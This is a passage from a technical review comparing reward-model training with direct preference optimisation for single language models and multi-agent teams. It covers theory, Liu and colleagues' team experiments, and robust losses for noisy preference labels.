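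Shi and colleagues make this precise for answers of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the predicted reward gaps is, up to constants and minor factors,

$$\text{reward model: at most } \frac{k\log d}{n}, \qquad \text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}$$

If 10 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO needs more than 14 times as many comparisons for the same error.

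This advantage requires a reward model restricted to $k$ features, and finding the right ones can mean searching a huge number of combinations. A faster method has a weaker guarantee of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. DPO's lower bound applies only once $n$ is around $d^2$, or a million comparisons in this example. At that point the faster method's guarantee is about 0.008, which is weaker than DPO's guarantee of about 0.001. The proof therefore establishes the reward model's advantage only for the slow search. A faster method may still outperform DPO in practice, and in a test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, GPT-2 reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards when labels were scarce.

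### Meaning and wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, object that this proof relies on an unusual kind of reward model and an estimation method tailored to one particular reward. Their own explanation, which they test on ordinary language models, is that an implicit reward depends more on the exact words of an answer than an explicit reward model does.

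A standard reward model computes its score from a hidden representation $h$, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. If training changes only the final scoring layer, one update on a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ changes the score of another answer $\bar y$ by approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar y) = c\,\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

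where $c$ is positive. The score rises if the representation of $\bar y$ is closer in direction to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either.

An implicit reward comes from the probabilities of words, which must add up to 1. Suppose the preferred itinerary describes "a quiet hotel", and the model initially gives "quiet" and "peaceful" a probability of 0.3 each. If training raises "quiet" to 0.4 and the other words shrink in proportion, "peaceful" falls to 0.26. The synonym's implicit reward therefore falls, even though it means the same as the preferred word. Razin and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, with one-token answers and fixed representations, an implicit reward ranks unseen answers no better than chance. A standard reward model can rank them correctly.

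In a controlled test, models were trained to prefer four answers agreeing with a statement over four disagreeing with it. Standard reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the standard reward models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, so for paraphrases training had produced the reverse of the intended preference.

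The gap was smaller on realistic data. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chat | New chat answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | New maths answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
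| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit rewards did better when models trained on chat had to judge maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. They do rule out one popular explanation for the implicit reward's weakness, that a model must learn to write correct answers in order to judge them this way. They trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model couldn't write any correct routes.

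That result also shows why ranking accuracy is an incomplete test of DPO, since a model can rank answers well and still write bad ones. These experiments compared rankings, not the answers that trained models produced, and they used single models rather than teams. The weakness could also affect a team trained on a few dozen pairs, because the team will constantly encounter itineraries worded differently from the labelled ones.

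### Fixed datasets and labels collected during training

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, study a single model without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula. They treat training as a contest in which the model tries to write answers that people prefer to any rival's. With $n$ comparisons in a fixed dataset, a pessimistic algorithm falls short of the ideal by at most an amount proportional to

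$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

The coefficient $C$ is large when the preference model could be accurate on the recorded pairs but wrong about comparisons between the ideal policy and its rivals. If $C$ is 100 times larger, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many labels. The data must cover the ideal policy against every possible rival. This requirement resembles unilateral coverage, even though only one model is being trained.

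Ye and colleagues doubt that fixed datasets can meet this condition for language models. They cite an earlier training run in which the model's answers became, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as likely as under the starting model. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models with 7 and 2 billion parameters. Teams make the problem worse because the log-ratios of decentralised agents add up. If two agents each reach a ratio of $e^{25}$, the ratio for their joint answer is $e^{50}$. The guarantee is almost useless at these values, but training won't necessarily fail.

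New labels help because they concern what the model currently writes. According to work that Shi and colleagues cite, DPO needs less coverage when it collects pairs during training. They also analyse a way of choosing those pairs. Some consist of two answers from the current policy. Others contain one answer from each of two altered policies:

$$\pi_+ \propto \pi_\theta^{1+\eta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\eta}, \qquad \pi_- \propto \pi_\theta^{1-\eta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\eta}$$

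Suppose the reference policy picks itineraries A and B equally often, the current policy picks A four times as often as B, and $\eta = 0.5$. Then $\pi_+$ picks A eight times as often as B and $\pi_-$ picks it twice as often, so the pairs compare itineraries from a policy slightly further from the reference than the current policy with itineraries from one slightly closer to it. With this sampling, the DPO update approximates an update on the true objective. The approximation is less accurate when rewards are large or the policy fits them badly.

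None of this guarantees that a team's data will contain pairs of plans that differ in only one agent's part. Two new itineraries from the same team usually differ in both the hotel and the restaurants. When planning takes one turn, a trainer can create such pairs by recombining the halves of four attempts, as in the previous section. Each of the 16 resulting plans shares its hotel with three others and its restaurants with another three, so six more judgments would compare a given plan with every one of these 16 that changes only one agent's part. Those labels could teach a reward model that the two cities must match, but they would not remove DPO's difficulty in the Porto and Lisbon example.

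A comparator team like the one Liu and colleagues use can widen the data's coverage if it behaves differently from the team it is compared with. In their experiments, collecting pairs in rounds mostly worked better than using a fixed set.

### What unlabelled attempts can add

Zhang and colleagues' measure of coverage includes both uncertainty about which behaviour people prefer and uncertainty about what happens after each action. Unlabelled trajectories reduce only the second. For example, they can show how travellers usually respond to a first draft, but not whether those travellers preferred the final trip to another one.

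Two-stage training and direct value methods such as IPL can use unlabelled attempts, but DPO's loss cannot, because an unlabelled pair has no winner. A trainer can have a reward model choose the winner, which Razin and colleagues list among the common uses of reward models, but this brings back the reward model's errors and much of the computation it requires. The imitation model behind Zhang and colleagues' penalty needs no labels.

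More unlabelled attempts don't fill a gap in the labelled comparisons. If no labelled pair of itineraries differs only in its restaurants, the reward model's estimate of their effect will be a guess, and the model will apply that guess to every new itinerary it scores.

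## Direct and two-stage training tested on the same teams

Liu and colleagues trained the same small teams with MARLHF, their two-stage method, and with MADPO, their direct one. They conclude that MARLHF "generally outperforms" MADPO. This is fair for decentralised teams, where MARLHF did better on three of the four tasks, but when one central model wrote the whole response, each method did better on two.

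### The four tasks

Two of the tasks, Reddit summaries and trip planning, are already familiar. In the coding task, one agent writes a helper function and the other writes a main function that should call it. In the function-calling task, both agents see the same request and the same list of functions, and each writes some of the calls. For example, a request for the weather in Paris and Rome needs two calls, and the team fails if both agents write the call for Paris.

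All the models come from Alibaba's Qwen family. The centralised version of each team is a single model about the size of the two agents combined.

| Task | Each decentralised agent | Centralised model | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries | Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 4B | 250 | 250 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 66 | 16 |
| Function calls | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B | 160 | 40 |
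| Trips | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B | 60 | 22 |

### The main results

The next table gives averages over five training runs. The summary score is the scoring program's reward, rescaled to a maximum of 100. The other columns give the percentages of software tests passed, requests with correct function calls, and trips that met the commonsense constraints. "True reward" means reinforcement learning on the scoring program's reward, without preferences.

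| Team and training | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Trips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decentralised, untrained | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Decentralised, MARLHF | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Decentralised, MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Decentralised, true reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Single model, untrained | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| Centralised, MARLHF | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
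| Centralised, MADPO | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| Single model, true reward | 91.7 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 74.5 |

Decentralised MARLHF improved on the untrained team in every task. MADPO did so in three but made the trip planners much worse. None of their trips also met the budget and the traveller's specific requirements, compared with 13.1% for MARLHF and 8.3% for the untrained team. On the coding task, code from the two trained teams passed similar numbers of tests, but MARLHF's agents cooperated more. Their main function properly used the helper 40.2% of the time, compared with 28.5% for MADPO and 18.4% without training.

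Centralised teams mostly did better than decentralised ones, but they had much of that advantage before training. On function calls, centralised MARLHF finished nine points below an untrained single model of similar size, and centralised MADPO finished less than one point above it. The decentralised teams gained more from training on this task but still finished far behind.

The function-calling results also show that the learned reward did not fully capture which calls were correct. Decentralised agents made about one call each whether they trained with MARLHF or on the true reward, but those trained with MARLHF made the wrong call more often.

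### How much the test sets can show

There are only 16 coding problems, so MARLHF's 2.2-point lead over decentralised MADPO amounts to about a third of a problem per run. On function calls, MARLHF's 7.1-point lead is about three requests out of 40, and MADPO's 9.8-point lead in the centralised version is about four. The gap on trips is much larger, at more than six out of 22.

Five training runs reduce the effect of luck in training, but all five use the same test tasks. If those tasks are a random sample, the choice of tasks alone could give the gap between the methods a standard error of up to 9 points on function calling and 14 on trips. The trip result would probably hold with a different set of tasks, but the order of the two methods on code and function calls could easily change. The summary task has 250 test posts, so its 6.6-point gap in MADPO's favour is less likely to depend on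 which posts the researchers picked.

Each task has a training set and a test set but no separate set for tuning. Liu and colleagues tuned settings such as the weight of old pairs separately for each method. If they used the test results to do this, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

### Does the coordination limit explain the gap?

In a decentralised team, MADPO's implicit reward is a sum of one term per agent, so it can't express a rule such as "both in Porto or both in Lisbon". If this limit matters in practice, MARLHF's lead over MADPO should be larger in decentralised teams than in centralised ones. The table gives this lead as MARLHF's score minus MADPO's.

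| Task | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries | −6.6 | +4.6 |
| Code | +2.2 | −1.4 |
| Function calls | +7.1 | −9.8 |
| Trips | +29.0 | +2.8 |

Three tasks fit the prediction. Function calling most closely matches the Porto and Lisbon example, because the two agents start from the same model and receive nearly identical instructions. Either agent could ask about Paris as long as the other asks about Rome, so the preference pairs may contain both arrangements and train each agent toward both questions.

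The result is reversed for summaries, and the scoring rule may explain why. It gives full marks for length when the second summary is 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the first. If the first agent always writes about 50 words and the second about 120, they get full marks without knowing what the other has written. Each agent can learn its usual length from its own term in the sum, so the mathematical limit on direct training hardly applies. The task shows that direct training doesn't always suffer in decentralised teams, which is consistent with the mathematics.

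The trip result, which shows the largest gap, is harder to explain this way. When balanced pairs cancel out, the agents should stay at the reference policy, which met the constraints on 66.2% of trips. But MADPO's agents fell to 41.5%, and Liu and colleagues report that training collapsed partway through. A single agent trained with ordinary DPO also got worse at planning trips, falling from 71.3% to 59.8%, even though a model that writes the whole plan has no difficulty matching hotels to restaurants.

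Part of the gap may therefore come from DPO's more general tendency to make both itineraries in a pair less likely. Centralised MADPO avoided the collapse, so dividing the work between agents may make the problem worse. Tracking the probabilities of both itineraries during training would show whether this happened.

### Old pairs, new pairs and more pairs

Liu and colleagues tested the value of collecting pairs in rounds by training decentralised teams with the same number of labels, collected in different ways. The offline version labels 80 pairs before training and keeps the 16 with the best winners. The online version labels 20 pairs in each of four rounds, adding the best four each time to those already kept. The standard version also collects pairs in rounds but gives older pairs less weight.

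| Method and data | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Trips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MARLHF, offline | 70.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 |
| MARLHF, online | 76.0 | 59.7 | 14.8 | 69.8 |
| MARLHF, online with decay | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| MADPO, offline | 87.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 46.8 |
| MADPO, online | 88.7 | 58.5 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| MADPO, online with decay | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |

After offline training, both methods scored below the untrained team on every task except summaries. For code, the timing of the labels mattered far more than the choice of method. MARLHF led by 23 points with offline data and by about one point with online data.

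MADPO's trip planners were the exception and did slightly worse with new pairs. Once their training began to collapse, each new round gave them worse itineraries to learn from.

MARLHF did best on every task when each round kept more than half of the old pairs' weight, while MADPO did best on most tasks when each round kept a fifth or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reward model needs varied examples to learn to tell good work from bad, whereas direct training benefits from a high proportion of good examples. This fits how the methods work, since a reward model can learn from a poor early itinerary, but MADPO raises the probability of whatever won, including a poor itinerary that beat a worse one.

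Labelling more pairs in advance helped both methods on summaries and function calls, and MARLHF gained more. It didn't help on code. No matter how many pairs the researchers added, one agent ended up doing all the work and the other did nothing, probably because the untrained models almost never produced an example of real cooperation. On trip planning, results improved as the number of pairs rose from about 40 to 100, then declined beyond 120. The researchers think the extra pairs diluted the few good itineraries.

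### Learning from a stronger team

The comparator, which supplies the other attempt in each pair, is normally a copy of the team. Liu and colleagues also tried comparators built from models two and four times as large, and from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model from another company. Each cell lists MARLHF's result first, then MADPO's.

| Comparator | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Trips |
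|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same size | 86.3 / 92.9 | 61.0 / 58.8 | 22.7 / 15.6 | 70.5 / 41.5 |
| Twice the size | 66.9 / 61.3 | 48.8 / 49.2 | 18.8 / 3.8 | 56.4 / 43.2 |
| Four times the size | 66.5 / 71.8 | 50.0 / 49.8 | 22.9 / 21.9 | 65.6 / 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.1 / 74.6 | 63.5 / 65.7 | 21.8 / 22.7 | 71.2 / 47.4 |

Using comparison models twice as large lowered seven of the eight results, perhaps because the small agents couldn't reproduce what the larger ones did. Using DeepSeek's attempts for comparison helped MADPO on three tasks and made little difference to MARLHF except on summaries.

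With DeepSeek as the comparator, MADPO led on every task except trips, although its leads on code and function calls were tiny. So MARLHF's general advantage in decentralised teams depends partly on which model supplies the other response in each pair. MADPO may benefit more because it learns directly from the comparator's text whenever the comparator wins. MARLHF uses that text only to fit the reward model, then improves the agents on their own attempts.

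The function-calling result is also relevant to the coordination limit, because MADPO's agents caught up with MARLHF even though they were as decentralised as before. One possible reason is that DeepSeek tended to divide the calls the same way each time, which would have given the agents a consistent convention to copy.

Decentralised agents did not benefit from having their attempts compared with those of a centralised model that had access to all the information. They passed 20.3% of the coding tests with MARLHF and 16.5% with MADPO, down from 50.0% before training. A centralised model can write a main function that fits its helper exactly, but an agent that copies this main function can't know what its partner's helper will look like. On the other three tasks, using the centralised model's attempts lowered MARLHF's performance more than MADPO's.

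### Critics and a third agent

Adding critics, the networks that predict future reward, removed nearly all of MARLHF's gain on summaries. The score fell from 86.3 to 23.9 with one critic for the whole team and to 26.7 with a critic for each agent, compared with 22.9 for the untrained team. On the other three tasks, teams trained with either kind of critic scored below the untrained team. The score on trips fell to 37.5% with the shared critic and 14.6% with separate critics.

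With the true reward, a shared critic produced the best decentralised teams in the study, scoring 95.2 on summaries, 75.2% on code, 53.4% on function calls and 84.3% on trips. The problems with critics came from fitting them to a learned reward, particularly one that changed in every round. A more accurate reward model might therefore improve MARLHF both by giving the agents better scores and by making critics usable.

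Liu and colleagues tried three-agent teams on the two tasks that could be divided further. For the trip task, they split the activities agent into one for meals and one for sightseeing.

| Task | Agents | Untrained | MARLHF | MADPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Function calls | 2 | 12.8 | 22.7 | 15.6 |
| Function calls | 3 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Trips | 2 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 41.5 |
| Trips | 3 | 63.1 | 72.6 | 44.3 |

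On function calls, adding a third agent helped the untrained team, but preference training then raised the team's score by only 0.9 points with MARLHF and lowered it by 2.4 with MADPO. On trips, both methods did slightly better with three agents than with two. Splitting meals from sightseeing gives each agent a narrower job, whereas a third function-calling agent is one more partner whose choices the others have to guess. Three-agent teams are small, so these results provide little evidence of how either method would work with dozens of agents.

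### What the extra computing buys

Training time and memory are most directly comparable in centralised trip planning, because each method ran on one graphics card of the same type. MARLHF took 11 hours, training on the true reward took 5 and MADPO took 4. Peak memory was similar, at 120, 110 and 100 gigabytes respectively. With seven more hours of training, MARLHF scored 2.8 percentage points higher than MADPO, a difference of less than one trip in the test set.

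With the decentralised trip planners, MADPO also used fewer resources than two-stage training, but its team performed worse than an untrained one. A developer with a decentralised team could reasonably try MADPO first and check whether it beats the untrained agents, if there are enough test tasks to detect a difference.

### What the scoring program supplied

A program labelled the pairs for all of these results, without any human judgment. Its labels never contradicted each other, and it could distinguish between two itineraries that most people would call equally good. It also chose which four pairs to keep in each round, so the methods received more information from the program than its comparisons alone.

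There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 pairs from 20, so the choice of which pairs to keep can carry up to 12.2 bits of information, compared with at most 4 bits for the labels on those pairs.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward may not be available for choosing pairs, and suggest using a learned reward model or a metric that people specify instead. For MADPO, a learned model would reintroduce the reward model that direct training is meant to avoid. Selecting pairs by true reward may also have favoured MADPO, because it removes poor winners that direct training would otherwise imitate but that a reward model might have learned something from.

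For summaries, the program's score was also the reported result. Half of the available points come from the ratios of length and distinct words between the two summaries. MADPO's win on this task therefore shows that it learned a simple numerical rule well, but not that readers would prefer its summaries. The other tasks use separate measures of success, such as software tests, so their results are better evidence of useful work.

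### Earlier comparisons on single models

Researchers have compared DPO with reward-model methods much more often on single models than on teams. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarizes two such studies from 2024. Xu and others found that the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, when carefully tuned, beat DPO. Ivison and others found that PPO improved on DPO by 2.5%, while better preference data improved results by 8%.

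Shi and colleagues link such results to the quality of the reward. Xu and others used a perfect reward signal in some of their experiments, and Ivison and others found that PPO did better than DPO when it had a good reward model. In the original DPO paper, by contrast, PPO lost to DPO using a reward model that was built on the small GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes through the data. If reward quality explains these differences, MARLHF's weak function-calling results partly reflect a poor reward model, and better rewards could widen its lead.

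However, many of these comparisons change two things at once. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that two-stage training consistently beats purely offline methods in academic, industrial and open-source tests. But unlike offline DPO, two-stage training also learns from new attempts.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the effect of training on newly written answers from the effect of the loss function. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on maths problems, scored by an answer checker, and on ordinary user requests, scored by a reward model. Offline DPO used answers written before training, while online DPO wrote new ones for every update. An intermediate version refreshed the model that wrote the answers every ten updates. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm,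 also used new answers for every update. GPT-4o judged the answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of user requests.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every ten updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered little compared with new answers, which had a large effect. This agrees with the coding result for teams, where MADPO nearly caught up once it had new pairs.

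It doesn't show that a trainer can do without a reward model, because on user requests the same reward model scored the answers for GRPO and chose the best and worst ones for DPO. Online DPO of this kind is a reward-model method with a different loss. MADPO's new pairs would have to come from people, who can label a few batches but not thousands of answers between updates. The version refreshed every ten updates makes human labelling look more feasible, since it shows that the pairs can be slightly out of date, but ten updates is still a short gap.

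### Comparisons with an answer checker

Reinforcement learning needs no learned reward when a program can check the answers. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) used such programs to train 8-billion-parameter models to obey precise instructions about their output. The same programs supplied the rewards for GRPO and the preference pairs for DPO, with each pair containing one answer that met every requirement and one that didn't. GRPO consistently did better with the same prompts and starting models. The pair labels resemble those in the team experiments, but GRPO also had every new answer scored by the checker, so the result is better evidence about training on new attempts with exact scores than about using a learned reward model.

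Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did about 240 training runs in one software framework, so that differences in code couldn't affect the results. On school maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% when trained with a version of GRPO, 54.4% when trained to imitate correct solutions, and 49.1% when trained with DPO. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms, both measured after the first of three passes, reached only 39.6% and 5.2%. If Li had compared DPO with only one of these two, DPO would have looked far better than reinforcement learning.

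The advantage of reinforcement learning also disappeared on harder problems, where five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other. Li also tested 20 versions of the DPO loss, and none was significantly better than the original, so a new loss function alone seems unlikely to fix MADPO's trip planners.

Model size may matter more. SimPO was the worst of the direct methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion. Li didn't run reinforcement learning at the larger size, so we don't know whether GRPO would have kept its lead over DPO. Still, SimPO's reversal is a reason not to assume that a ranking from teams of 1.7- to 4-billion-parameter agents applies to teams of larger agents.

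### The starting model can reverse the order

Other recent comparisons show little difference between the methods. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives average scores for DPO, GRPO and PPO on three small models, and on each model the three scores are within 0.25 points of one another. With Llama 3.2, DPO scored highest at 6.45 and PPO lowest at 6.23, while the untrained model scored 6.33. When training changes scores this little, comparing them can't show much about how the algorithms differ.

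*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found much larger differences on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. It compared DPO with training directly on a reward. Training started from either a standard instruction-following model or the same model after further imitation training (supervised fine-tuning). The table gives win rates against the original instruction-following model, excluding ties.

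| Training | Qwen (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| DPO, no imitation first | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| Direct reward, no imitation first | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| DPO after imitation | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| Direct reward after imitation | 73.8 | 75.9 |

For Qwen, the better method depended on whether the team had imitation training first. Without imitation, training on a reward led by about 25 points, but after imitation DPO led by about eight. Most of DPO's apparent improvement came from the imitation stage, which alone reached 79.0%. For Gemma, training on a reward did better both with and without imitation. These comparisons are indirect because the win rates don't come from testing the two methods against each other.

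These results suggest a small experiment for the trip-planning team, whose agents went straight from a general instruction-following model to preference training. Fine-tuning them first on a few dozen good itineraries would show whether MADPO collapses because of the direct loss itself or because the agents had to learn the task from scratch through that loss.

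## When human feedback is noisy, inconsistent or misled

In Liu and colleagues' formal framework, the annotator knows the true reward. Real annotators make mistakes, disagree with each other and sometimes can't see what went wrong. The standard Bradley-Terry loss makes four assumptions about them:

- Everyone who labels has the same underlying reward in mind.
- People pick the worse plan only by chance, mostly when two plans are close in quality, and one mistake has nothing to do with the next.
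- Preferences are consistent, so if most people prefer A to B and B to C, most also prefer A to C.
- The person who judges can see everything that matters.

Two-stage training, MADPO and O-MAPL all rely on this loss, but they pass its errors on to the agents in different ways.

### Labels flipped at random

Suppose 90% of travellers prefer itinerary A to B, but a faulty form swaps 20% of the labels. If $q^*$ is the true rate and $\alpha$ the share of flipped labels, the observed rate is

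$$q = (1-\alpha)\,q^* + \alpha\,(1-q^*) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The reward gap that the Bradley-Terry formula infers is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so it shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. Large gaps shrink more than small ones:

| True preference for A | Observed preference | True gap | Inferred gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

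The better plan still ranks higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. But the inferred gap between two plans can't exceed 1.39, so a disastrous plan starts to look merely poor.

In two-stage training, the reward model learns the smaller gap while the KL penalty stays the same, so the agents stay closer to the reference policy. DPO's target log-ratio gap falls from $2.20/\eta$ to $1.05/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, it falls from 22 to 10.5, and the policy still picks A almost every time. In direct value learning, the gap determines how much more weight imitation gives to the better action. For a one-step task with $\eta = 1$, the better action's weight falls from 9 times the other's to 2.8 times, which brings training closer to copying every recording equally.

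These figures assume unlimited labels. MARLHF and MADPO keep only four pairs per round, and if each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, at least one of the four is wrong 59% of the time. Older pairs can outweigh the wrong one. As rounds accumulate, the stored pairs can together count as much as 20 new pairs in MARLHF, but only 5 in MADPO, where their weight decays faster. A wrong label should therefore do more harm in MADPO, where it also directly raises the probability of the worse trip.

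### Tests with noisy data

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models' accuracy barely changed until 30–40% of the labels were flipped, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Both results match the formula's predictions.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, found larger losses in 3-billion-parameter reward models. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced accuracy on RewardBench from 83.9% to 60.6% for a model trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, but only from 66.5% to 64.4% for one trained on HH-RLHF. An estimated 20–30% of the HH-RLHF labels are already unreliable, which may explain the smaller drop.

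They also flipped 20% of the labels for DPO, and its win rate fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness. Reward-model accuracy and DPO win rates are on different scales, so these results can't show which method is less affected by noise.

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches more directly, but it varies the quality of the answers in the pairs instead of the accuracy of the labels. In a 160-million-parameter model, poor answers hurt DPO more than two-stage training, probably because DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer even if that answer is poor.

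None of the team experiments described earlier added the same noise to the preference labels for both routes. The StarCraft results come closest, because Bui and colleagues' rule-based labels were probably less accurate than GPT-4o's. The average win rate was lower with the rule-based labels, by 5.1 points for two-stage training and 3.4 points for O-MAPL. This is only weak evidence for direct value learning, because the two-stage baseline was already doing badly and the two sets of labels differed in more than their error rates.

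### Correcting for a known error rate

Let $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ be the usual loss, where $\Delta$ is the gap in implicit reward in favour of the labelled winner. If a trainer knows that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, there are two common ways to adjust it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smoothed}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

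Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduces rDPO, whose loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels.

Correcting the loss and smoothing have opposite effects on the inferred gap. In the example above, correction raises the gap from 1.05 to its true value of 2.20, while smoothing lowers it to 0.59. Smoothing therefore protects against overconfidence but doesn't undo the noise.

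The correction has a drawback when labels are scarce. On a single pair, ordinary DPO pushes less as the gap grows, and smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ stops pushing at a gap of 1.39. The corrected loss always pushes with a strength of at least $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, here one third, so only contradictory labels on similar pairs can stop it, and a dataset of a few dozen labels may not contain any.

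Both losses can also be used to train reward models. Zhang, Jing and colleagues tested them on five combinations of training and test data. With 20% of labels flipped, average accuracy was 67.8% with the standard loss, 69.9% with smoothing and 70.0% with the correction. With 40% flipped, the standard loss did best, at 62.8%, compared with 61.9% for smoothing and 62.3% for the correction.

Some errors also depend on the pair being compared. For example, tired annotators might make more mistakes on long itineraries, so one error rate won't fit the whole dataset. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested direct methods on such errors. DPO and SimPO degraded the most, while smoothing and rDPO were moderately robust. The paper proposes FA-DPO, which uses features such as length to learn how likely each label is to be wrong.

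### Preparing for the worst case

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, don't assume that the trainer knows the error rate. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from the share $q$ of votes for A and trains on the worst rate $p$ within a range around it:

$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the width of the range. The loss is linear in $p$, so the worst rate is always at one end of the range. This rate is $q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ if the policy currently favours A, and $q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ if it favours B.

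If 74% of the votes are for A and $\rho = 0.1$, the range runs from 0.60 to 0.88. Once the policy leans towards A, it trains as if only 60% of people preferred A, and it aims for a gap of 0.41 instead of 1.05. If the vote is closer than about 65 to 35, the range includes 0.5, and the loss is smallest when the policy has no preference between the two plans.

With only one vote per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the range has no width and the method is ordinary DPO. A trainer therefore needs several votes on each pair or a judge model that gives probabilities.

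The table shows how often the answers of a small language model, Phi-3-mini, beat the dataset's preferred answers according to a reward model.

| Training | No flips (%) | 30% flipped (%) | 60% flipped (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| DrDPO, an earlier robust method | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho = 0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

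Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperformed the other two methods at every noise level, but both beat it at 30%. The 60% noise level is also an odd test of robustness. When 60% of labels are flipped, a response that people truly prefer 90% of the time wins only 42% of the labels. Most labels then favor the wrong response, and a cautious method does better simply because it learns less from them.

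In a second test, a model wrote rules for deciding which mothers in a health programme should get phone calls. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 45.0% for DPO. With no labels flipped, DPO-PRO won only 35.3%. Noise shouldn't improve a method this much, so something else probably affected these results.

### Finding and removing bad pairs

A trainer can also look for wrong labels, which tend to keep a high loss throughout training. But a reward model that has already learned a mistake will have a low loss on pairs that agree with it, so Zhang, Jing and colleagues train two reward models at once. In each batch, each model selects the 70–80% of pairs with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them.

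With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4%. A single model that filtered its own data reached 67.6%. The researchers also applied the method to DPO by training two policies. This version had an average win rate of 76.3% over three tasks and three noise levels, against 71.6% for rDPO. Using it for a team of two agents would mean training four.

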